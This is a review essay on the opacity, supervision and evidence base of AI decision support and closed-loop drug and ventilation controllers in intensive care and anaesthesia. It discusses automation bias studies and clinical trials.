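Learned systems can perform worse when patients, equipment and medical practice change after training, so developers update them. Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that updating creates a new kind of opacity. The paper is a philosophical argument about systems that advise people, such as diagnostic software.

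It starts from two kinds of opacity that already affect neural networks. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the training data produced the network's settings. Inference opacity means they cannot say why a particular input leads to a particular output. Update opacity means they cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

People learn when to rely on a system by using it. After several months, a nurse has a mental model of what her controller usually does and when to doubt it. When an update changes the controller, her mental model stays the same. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with an AI system until they learned its new behaviour. Hatherley argues that users who cannot find out what has changed will take longer to relearn the system and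 may make avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

This can happen even when the new version is better on average. Suppose the old version was right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 90. If those 90 include only 72 of the original 80, users face eight new errors in cases where they have learned to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score would be 72/80, or 0.9. Developers can aim for a higher score, but they usually give up some of the improvement to get it. Hatherley adds that calculating the score requires a known right answer, which often doesn't exist in sepsis.

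Explaining individual outputs does not solve the problem. Suppose a continually learning controller responds to a pressure of 57 with a rate of 0.148 in March and 0.164 in June. Both times, the explanation on the screen is that the pressure was well below target. This may be true, but the nurse cannot learn from it why the dose went up between March and June, or whether the controller now gives more drug in other situations too.

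She would need a bi-factual explanation, which compares two things that actually happened. Hatherley notes that researchers have paid little attention to producing these explanations, and expects that they, like current methods, would only approximate a model's reasoning. Some current methods have produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

One objection is that people and clinical guidelines also change, often without explanation. Hatherley accepts that this causes problems too, as when frequent changes to advice on protective equipment confused doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague who has changed her mind can answer questions about the change.

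Announcing every change would not help much either. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that trivial notices would overload users, and they propose disclosing only changes large enough to affect how people should rely on the system. They also note that a clinician in acute care may have no time to read the notices. Regulatory approval does not remove the problem, because a permitted update can still change what users should expect.

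### Do self-tuning controllers have the same problem?

A self-tuning controller meets only part of Hatherley's definition. It changes during treatment without any retraining, so once the noradrenaline controller has raised its gain, the same blood pressure leads to a higher infusion rate. But the definition also requires that experts cannot explain the difference, and in this case they can, because the device raised only one number, its gain, after the patient responded weakly.

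The nurse may still be unable to find this out. Ferrario and Hatherley extend the idea to recalibration, new thresholds and redesigned interfaces, and they ask whether a particular user can get the relevant information and use it in time. By that standard, a controller that does not display its gain is opaque to her. Her understanding of the controller could go out of date within one shift. The gain would also reset with the next patient, so what she learned from one patient could mislead her about the next.

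Self-tuning could also make a bleed harder to notice, because the controller would raise its gain if the bleeding patient responded less to noradrenaline.

However, a simple explanation would help much more here than with a neural network. From a line reading "Gain 0.006, started at 0.004", the nurse could see what had changed and that her patient was responding weakly. Designers can also limit the gain and test the device at both ends of the range. These advantages shrink as settings are added, because a nurse could make little sense of a dozen interacting numbers. A continually learning controller with thousands of settings would have the full problem that Hatherley describes.

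### Does opacity matter if performance is proven?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it helps, even though how it works is still not settled. A defender of opaque controllers can argue that they should also be accepted if trials show that they help.

Computational reliabilism, a more general defence, holds that a person is justified in accepting a computer's result if a reliable process produced it. Supporters of the theory conclude that doctors should defer to a system if it is more reliable than they are. Some critics add that requiring interpretable systems could harm patients, because those systems may be less accurate.

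Hatherley replies that it is usually unclear whether the doctor or the system is more reliable. A system might outperform doctors across a population but do worse for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Hatherley also doubts that interpretable systems have to be less accurate, and argues that the combined performance of the clinician and the system matters most.

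One aspect of a controller's reliability is easier to measure when the controller has a target. Joosten's trial, for example, compared how long patients spent with low blood pressure under automated and manual control. But a controller that holds blood pressure steady can also hide a bleed, so this measure is of little use for understanding the situations in which a supervisor has to step in.

The comparison with lithium also supports the other side. Doctors may not know exactly how lithium works, but they know which blood levels are toxic, which other drugs make it dangerous and which symptoms mean the patient should stop taking it, so they can predict how the treatment will fail. Lithium also stays the same after the trial, unlike a continually learning controller.

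A nurse supervising a controller needs similar knowledge. A hospital might buy a controller because it develops a fault only once in 200 shifts, but the nurse cannot tell from that rate whether tonight's readings are wrong. She needs to recognise the signs of failure, such as a flat arterial trace, a rate close to the ceiling or a patient whose pressure repeatedly differs from the prediction. She can do this without following the calculation behind every dose.

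How much opacity is acceptable therefore depends on what the supervisor has to do. Nobody can step in before an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock, so evidence about the device alone counts for a lot. If a hospital expects a nurse to catch a controller's failures, researchers need to test the nurse and the controller together, including when the controller fails. Zhao similarly argues that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a decision-support recommendation, so the patient's treatment follows a joint policy of the clinician and the system.

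No one can yet defend learned dosing policies by pointing to proven performance. Zhao finds that researchers have developed many policies from old records but have little evidence from using them on patients. Zhao also warns that a good score on past data does not show that a policy will improve care. Randomised trials of noradrenaline controllers have so far tested engineered rules, which are also much easier to inspect than learned policies.

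## Do clinicians stop unsafe doses, and do explanations help them?

Researchers have mainly studied this question with decision support. They show clinicians recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how often the clinicians follow them. All the experiments below are of this kind, so none tested a controller that gives treatment itself. The closest is a simulation at Imperial College London, in which physicians said whether they would stop a dose if a machine were about to give it.

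### A simulated ward round with unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the bedside nurse.

The physician assessed each patient and chose rates of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A screen then showed the doses an AI system recommended. The physician could revise the prescription and ask for a senior opinion. Finally, Festor and colleagues asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if these were going to be given automatically, because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

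The AI system was fictional. The researchers wrote its recommendations in the style of a reinforcement-learning program and told the physicians that it had done well on past data but had not been tested prospectively. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first recommendation was always safe. The unsafe recommendations were extreme. For example, one advised a very large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

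| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Physician would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average shift in the physician's own noradrenaline dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations, because it also counts trials in which the physician would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that the senior colleague would probably have rejected it. However, the abstract compares the 92% with a figure of 29% for safe advice, which counts only stops. Physicians also wanted a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any advice, so many of these requests may have had nothing to do with the AI. And if a controller had been giving the drug, the patient would have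 kept receiving it until the senior colleague arrived. For a controller, the more relevant figure is 83% (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%), which means about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead.

Unsafe advice also affected what the physicians prescribed themselves, so a doctor can refuse a machine's dose and still write a worse prescription because she has seen it. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08, which is large compared with the starting rate of 0.10 in the invented septic shock example. The physicians did not move all the way to the unsafe dose, and those who moved furthest tended to be the ones who asked for help.

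In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. The nurse was a stranger to most of the physicians, and a trusted colleague on a real ward might be more persuasive.

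### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

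The physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart any more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation would have looked wrong immediately. A nurse who has not thought about the dose for three hours would have to check the patient's data to reach the same conclusion.

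Four explanations appeared on the screen along with each recommendation:

- a description in words of how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives (the difference in Q-values)
- the predicted effect of the dose on short-term mortality
- the five pieces of patient data that contributed most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the advice

If clinicians use explanations to find flaws in bad advice, as advocates hope, they might study them more closely when the advice is unsafe. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, explanations received an average of 94 gaze fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect one reliably, so the 25% increase could be real.

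Every recommendation came with all four explanations, so the stop rate can't be compared with the rate among physicians who saw none. A larger sample would not have solved this problem. The eye-tracking results give a reason to doubt that the explanations kept physicians from following unsafe advice, but they are far from proof that explanations are useless.

The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They rated the past cases only 1.4, yet looked at them more than at any other type after the researchers adjusted for each explanation's size on the screen. They may have been trying to work out what the past cases meant. A hospital that asked clinicians which display they found useful would therefore learn little about how they would use it.

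### What the stop rates would mean on a ward

One recommendation in three was unsafe in the simulation. A controller that was unsafe this often would never be used on patients, so the stop rates should be applied to a case where unsafe doses are rare. Suppose a controller chooses 1,000 doses and 10 are unsafe. If the supervisors behaved like the physicians at Imperial, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe doses and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 3% of the doses they stopped would be unsafe.

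| | Imperial simulation | Invented ward, same stop rates | Invented ward, staff reluctant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses | 76 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe doses stopped | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| Safe doses | 152 | 990 | 990 |
| Safe doses stopped | 44 | 287 | 20 |
| Share of stops that were right | 59% | 3% | 13% |

The noradrenaline controller recalculates every five minutes, so 1,000 actions would take about three and a half days. With 295 stops in that time, staff would interrupt the controller every 17 minutes on average. They would soon give up on the device or become much more reluctant to stop it.

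The last column shows how reluctance to intervene could let more unsafe doses through. It uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to act. It assumes that each dose gives the supervisor an impression of danger, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that unsafe doses seem more dangerous on average. If supervisors stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones, the two averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If they could tell the doses apart just as well but waited for a stronger impression before acting, so that they stopped only 2% of safe doses, they would stop only 29% of unsafe ones, and about seven in ten unsafe doses would reach the patient.

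Real supervisors would probably become more reluctant to stop doses, because vigilance falls when a device is nearly always right and every needless stop makes work. They would probably also find unsafe doses harder to recognise. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on extreme errors may have inflated the stop rate. The physicians in their study were also under no time pressure. The 19 with eye-tracking data spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, with no other patients to look after.

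Perhaps the most important difference is that the physicians were asked whether they would stop the dose, while a nurse working a night shift is not asked this every five minutes.

Festor and colleagues asked for one decision on each patient, which made the answers easier to compare but also left out dangers that build up slowly. In the earlier example of a hidden bleed, each five-minute increase averaged only about 0.004, so a physician asked about any one of them would have had no reason to stop it.

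Watching a system for longer does not guarantee that people will learn when it is wrong. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians saw an AI classification and then the outcome of giving or withholding a treatment, and they struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. They at least saw an outcome for every patient, whereas the supervisor of a controller may never find out which of its doses were poor.

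Staff who knew a controller well might stop fewer safe doses, though, without missing more of the unsafe ones. Intensive care physicians seldom prescribe hourly doses, so the task was unfamiliar to them. They also disagreed with one another. Among the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, first choices of fluid rate differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 mL per hour. A "safe" recommendation could therefore look strange to a competent doctor.

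### Physicians who improved on weak advice

The stop question at Imperial had only two answers, but a doctor using decision support can also order something close to the recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that this third option made a large difference.

The system was a learned model that only advised doctors. It searched intensive care records for the 100 cases most like the current patient, grouped them by treatment, and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' actual treatments. Doctors are most likely to want help with complex cases, but the system's advantage disappeared in some of these, such as patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems.

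Sivaraman and colleagues wrote up six complex cases and recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician worked through four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatment plans. The physicians had no AI advice for one case, and each received one randomly assigned type of advice for the rest. Five sepsis experts had already scored every plan without seeing the AI's recommendations, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that patient.

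| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more room for independent judgement. No type of advice significantly improved on having no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), so it remains unclear whether the AI helped at all.

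The evidence is clearer that the physicians did much better than the AI. When a recommendation was poor, they often seem to have chosen a plan next to it, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Seven participants, five of them in the single-recommendation group, wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

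The same group also showed signs of automation bias. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% among physicians who had not seen the recommendation. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Physicians also chose good treatments less often when the AI warned against them.

The 31.8% may be the most useful number for treatment controllers, because a controller running this model would follow its own recommendation every time. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly say that testing a model alone effectively simulates a system acting autonomously or doctors following it uncritically. The physicians reached 56.3% because they could correct the plan before anyone carried it out, a step that a treatment controller removes.

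The 31.8% does not predict how well such a controller would do on an ordinary ward. The researchers picked difficult cases, where the model was known to be weaker. They also measured agreement with experts, who could be wrong, rather than patient outcomes.

### When the error is plausible

Clinicians do worse when errors are less obvious than the doses at Imperial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, a learned system that only gave advice. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

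The physicians who received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer, because they include three cases with no planted error and because consulting the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. Training did not fully protect the physicians, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because everyone had received it.

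An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

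The radiologists resisted wrong advice far less than the physicians at Imperial did. The frequency of errors cannot explain the difference, because it was similar for both groups (30% for the radiologists and 33% at Imperial). A more likely reason is that a mammogram rating can be wrong by one category and still look reasonable. The physicians at Imperial had also chosen their own dose before they saw the AI's.

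### Seven per cent of what?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reported an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the system they tested advised on a measurement and had no role in treatment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they saw the same images again with estimates from a learned system that detects cells.

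Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right the first time switched to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate.

That total includes all the assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, as well as those in which the expert had been wrong from the start. A more accurate AI would lower the rate even if the experts accepted all of its output.

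The same 38 errors look different as a share of the verdicts that changed. Experts reversed their first verdict to agree with the AI 67 times, and 29 of those reversals corrected a mistake. The other 38, or 57%, introduced one. The choice of denominator matters just as much for the Imperial results:

| Study | Errors counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 correct verdicts overturned | 560 assessments with AI | 7% |
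| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 correct verdicts overturned | 67 verdicts changed to match the AI | 57% |
| Festor and colleagues | 13 unsafe doses not stopped | 228 trials | 6% |
| Festor and colleagues | 13 unsafe doses not stopped | 76 unsafe recommendations | 17% |

A hospital needs to know how often clinicians fail when the device is wrong. In the pathology study, that rate would be the 38 errors divided by the number of times the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. The AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's own in 234 assessments. Dividing 38 by 234 gives 16%, but this mixes two definitions of error, since an estimate can be further from the truth and still be on the correct side of 25%.

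The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. On the invented ward with reluctant staff, 1,000 actions include ten unsafe doses, and the staff fail to stop seven of them. A manager could report a failure rate of 0.7%, although the staff missed 70% of the unsafe doses.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is known to be inconsistent, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often experts change their estimates anyway. Better evidence that the AI's number drew their estimates towards it comes from a statistical model of the final estimates, in which the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate 0.55. When the AI was the less accurate of the two, its weight fell to 0.30, so the experts gave poor advice less weight but were still influenced by it.

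Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown, which the Imperial simulation lacked. Overturned verdicts were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition. But the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and experts generally relied more on the AI when they were rushed. Larger errors are a concern for drug dosing, where the size of an error can be more important than whether one occurred.

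### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help radiologists make correct diagnoses. Each of 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

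Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

However, the format also changed how often the AI was right. GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the plain format, a difference of one case out of 20. If radiologists simply followed the advice, this could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. They note that this removed the cases in which the AI made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still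 had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness.

The radiologists' responses to wrong AI diagnoses matter most for safety. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% with little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not noticeably help them reject errors. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Giving them alternatives seems to have made the top answer more convincing.

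Other research is also mixed. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that clear, relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing ones could reduce it or make no difference. A clear, relevant explanation could therefore persuade a doctor to accept an unsafe dose.

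Clinicians are also more likely to read explanations in many of these experiments than they would be on a ward. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks. Someone reading a written case has a reason to read the explanation too, whereas a nurse supervising a controller would first need a reason to look at the screen.

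Displaying uncertainty might be more promising, because it could show the supervisor when to check a recommendation more closely. Festor and colleagues suggest that it may help users separate sound recommendations from flawed ones, but none of these experiments tested it separately. One of the explanations at Imperial was similar to an uncertainty display, since it described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The physicians saw it together with three other explanations, so its own effect is unknown.

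The experiments that offered several options provide some indirect evidence, and it is discouraging. A program that lists two or three good treatments shows the doctor that the choice is close, which the sepsis program in the earlier example failed to do for Patient A. Yet Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians who saw such lists did about as well as those with no advice. Some were confused when the options conflicted, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A range of acceptable doses on a single scale, like the display that Liu and colleagues designed, might be easier to use than a list of rival plans, but it would still need to be tested with clinicians, including in cases where the range is wrong.

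## What have trials and everyday use of closed-loop devices shown?

In the experiments on decision support, clinicians said what they would do about a recommendation. Trials of treatment controllers test devices that act by themselves on real patients, but they mostly measure patient outcomes, not how well anyone supervises the device. None of the controllers in the trials below learned its rules from data.

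### The ACTiVE trial of closed-loop ventilation

The ACTiVE trial compared closed-loop with conventional ventilation in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports its results for 1,201 adults, about four times as many patients as in the largest of the 51 trials in the systematic review *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024).

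The controller was INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical's ventilators. A clinician enters the patient's sex and height, selects a condition such as brain injury if one applies, and sets target ranges for oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. The ventilator adjusts the size and rate of the breaths, the oxygen fraction, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It uses formulas that physiologists published in 1950 and 1963. In the comparison group, staff chose the settings themselves, following a protocol of small breaths and regular checks on whether the patient could do more of the breathing.

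| Outcome | Closed loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days by day 28 (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days a patient was alive and breathing without the machine. Patients who died scored zero. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.06, so the trial showed no clear benefit or harm.

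The last two rows favour the controller, but neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because comparing many outcomes will produce some differences by chance.

Ventilation quality was better with the controller, meaning patients spent more time within safe ranges for breath size, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of the trial, only 13% of patients had enough data for this comparison. The Bottom Line adds that the conventional group received expert care, and that hospitals with fewer specialists might gain more from automation. Such hospitals might also find it harder to supervise the device.

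The trial gives little information about supervision. *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022) lists the planned outcomes, none of which concerned monitoring, overrides or workload. At least one author was affiliated with Hamilton Medical. The investigators did plan to record how many hours each patient spent in the assigned mode and why staff changed it. Patients in the closed-loop group spent a median of 96% of hours in that mode.

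For a patient who needs three days of ventilation, the other 4% is about three hours. Readers can't tell from this figure whether a nurse took over because she had spotted a mistake. It also leaves out smaller overrides, such as changing a target while the automatic mode stays on, and times when somebody should have taken over but didn't.

Death rates cannot fill this gap. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published rates runs from about 5 percentage points fewer deaths with the controller to 6 points more. Unnoticed errors that killed one patient in 200 would raise the death rate by half a point, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

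### Anaesthesia: better control under close watch

Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, tested a self-tuning controller that gives three drugs at once: one for sedation, one for pain and one to relax the muscles. During the first minutes of anaesthesia, it fits a curve relating the estimated drug concentration to the patient's brain activity and calculates the dose that patient needs.

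The trial randomised 123 surgical patients in Japan, three of whom dropped out before surgery. All three effects were adequate for an average of 87% of the operation with the controller and 65% with manual dosing. Nagata's team had set out to show only that the controller was no worse than anaesthetists, partly so that colleagues wouldn't worry about their jobs.

The 22-point gap may overstate the clinical benefit. Pain control was adequate nearly all the time in both groups, so the difference came from sedation and muscle relaxation. A monitor measured relaxation by stimulating a nerve four times and counting the muscle twitches, and any count other than one was scored as inadequate. Nagata and colleagues consider muscle relaxation less important than pain control or sedation, and say some operations do not need it to be steady throughout.

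An anaesthetist also watched each patient continually during automatic dosing, so the 87% figure applies to a controller under full-time supervision. Nagata and colleagues recommend the same supervision in clinical use, although vigilance research gives reason to doubt that people can sustain it when they rarely need to intervene.

The controller had a minimum concentration for the sedative, to prevent patients from waking during surgery. One patient was often too deeply sedated even at that minimum, but the controller could not go any lower. The software was working as designed, so the supervising anaesthetist might have had to notice the problem without a fault alarm.

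The second trial, *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025), involved 52 patients having burn surgery in Lille. The controller gave only remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, and followed fixed rules that the paper prints in full. The controller calculated an index of the body's reaction to pain from variations in heart rate. It generally increased the infusion when the index was low and falling and decreased it when the index was high and rising, and it stopped the infusion if systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg.

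The controller changed the infusion rate a median of 57 times per operation, compared with 7 by hand. Patients in the automatic group received 18% less remifentanil. Despite the more frequent changes, the pain index was between 50 and 70 for a median of 46% of the time in both groups.

The abstract also reports that patients spent a median of 4.2% of the time with unstable blood pressure or heart rate under automatic control, compared with 19.4% under manual control. These medians include only the patients who had an unstable episode, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the manual group. More than half of the patients in each group had none, so the median across all patients would be zero in both. The episodes tended to be shorter with the controller, but the trial does not show that fewer patients had them.

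Unlike ACTiVE, this trial counted interruptions. Anaesthetists stopped the automatic mode to give extra remifentanil in 9 of 26 patients, once in five patients and twice in four. These 13 interruptions amount to about one for every two hours of surgery. The count shows that the anaesthetists were willing to step in, but not whether they did so whenever they should have.

The supervising anaesthetists were two of the paper's authors, and a third author, an engineer, stood by in case the software malfunctioned. The study is therefore a poor test of Hureau and colleagues' belief that any anaesthetist could easily understand the system. Its rules are certainly simpler than a neural network, but an anaesthetist who had never seen them might not know why the infusion had just slowed down.

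### How control can improve while supervision gets worse

Controllers are commonly judged by time in range, the share of time that a measurement spends near its target. This mostly reflects how a controller performs during normal operation, but supervision matters most during rare failures.

Suppose manual control of noradrenaline keeps a patient's blood pressure in range for 80% of 1,000 hours, and a controller achieves 95%. Once in those 1,000 hours, a sensor drifts and the true pressure leaves the range until somebody notices. A nurse adjusting the pump by hand notices after 5 minutes, while a nurse supervising the controller takes 45. The extra 40 minutes reduce the controller's time in range by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it still beats manual control by almost 15 points, even though the response to the failure took nine times as long.

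The score might not fall at all. If researchers take the blood pressure from the same faulty sensor, they will count those 45 minutes as time in range.

Besides using the monitor, Nagata and colleagues counted sedation as inadequate whenever the anaesthetist judged it unsuitable, for example because the patient moved. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the anaesthetist paying attention. If automation made anaesthetists less vigilant, they would record fewer problems and the controller's score would rise.

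A high time in range still matters because patients probably benefit from steadier treatment, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from slower responses to rare faults. Researchers would have to measure the benefit and the harm separately to find out, for instance by timing staff responses to sensor failures.

### Fewer adjustments and, in one study, more alarms

Several ventilation trials counted how often staff changed the settings by hand, and some also counted alarms. These three studies used INTELLiVENT-ASV. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* followed patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Botta, van Meenen and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, gave each patient three hours of each kind of ventilation,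 in random order. Van Haren, Nabben and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation*, studied the first three hours after heart surgery.

| Patients | Manual changes, automated against conventional | Alarms, automated against conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 24 with severe lung failure | 2 against 17 in 48 hours (median) | Not compared here |
| 53 in general intensive care | 0 against 2 in three hours (median, oxygen-related settings only) | 2 against 0 in three hours (median, oxygen-related alarms only) |
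| 220 after heart surgery | 0.7 against 1.9 per hour (mean) | 5.6 against 5.7 per hour (mean, critical alarms only) |

The reduction in manual changes is consistent across the studies, but the alarm results differ, perhaps because the studies counted different alarms in different patients. Botta and colleagues say inexperience cannot explain the extra alarms in their study, because the staff had used the automated mode extensively. They suggest that some alarms do not exist in conventional ventilation, such as one that sounds when the ventilator has raised the oxygen fraction above a high threshold and one that sounds when the oxygen controller switches itself off.

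Those alarms may be among the most useful to a supervisor. The first could warn that the machine is compensating for a patient who is getting worse, and the second that it has stopped adjusting the oxygen. But staff could easily miss them among the others. Automation reduced manual changes by an average of 0.8 and added 5.5 alarms per three-hour period.

van Haren and colleagues also counted how often nurses intervened to manage alarms. With automation, this happened 2.0 times per hour instead of 2.8, although critical alarms were equally common. That works out at 36 interventions per 100 alarms with automation and 49 without. The ventilator may have fixed more of the problems itself, so that nurses had less to do. They may also have become less inclined to respond. The counts would look the same either way.

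The nurses rated the automated mode 8.0 out of 10 for acceptance and the conventional approach 7.0. Van Haren and colleagues take the results as a sign that automation could reduce nurses' workload. Goossen and colleagues are more cautious. Of the 51 trials in their review, 16 reported on workload, and 15 of those favoured closed-loop ventilation. But these trials mostly counted manual changes, and they found that none had studied workload in sufficient detail.

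A nurse who adjusts the ventilator less often may instead spend the time checking what it has done, answering alarms or training colleagues. In *Beyond equipoise*, Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), several of them ACTiVE investigators, accept that automation could reduce, increase or merely redistribute workload. They call ACTiVE a missed opportunity because it did not measure nursing time, and want future trials to make caregiver burden a main outcome.

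They argue that many intensive care units now run short of nurses before ventilators. If two methods give patients the same results and one needs half the nursing time, the hospital can treat more people with it. This is a strong reason to measure workload, but workload alone would be a risky measure of success, because a nurse who has stopped checking the ventilator also has less work.

The effect on safety would also depend on what the hospital did with the time saved. The nurse could use it to examine her patients more often. If the hospital gave her another patient instead, she would have more tasks competing for her attention, which is when complacency is most likely. A trial that kept staffing the same in both groups could not show the effect of giving her another patient.

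### Whose skills did diabetes clinicians worry about?

Adjusting a ventilator by hand also gives staff practice. In the trial of patients with severe lung failure, staff made about one-eighth as many manual adjustments with the automated mode. This gives a rough idea of how much automation can reduce opportunities to practise, but it does not show how much skill staff lost.

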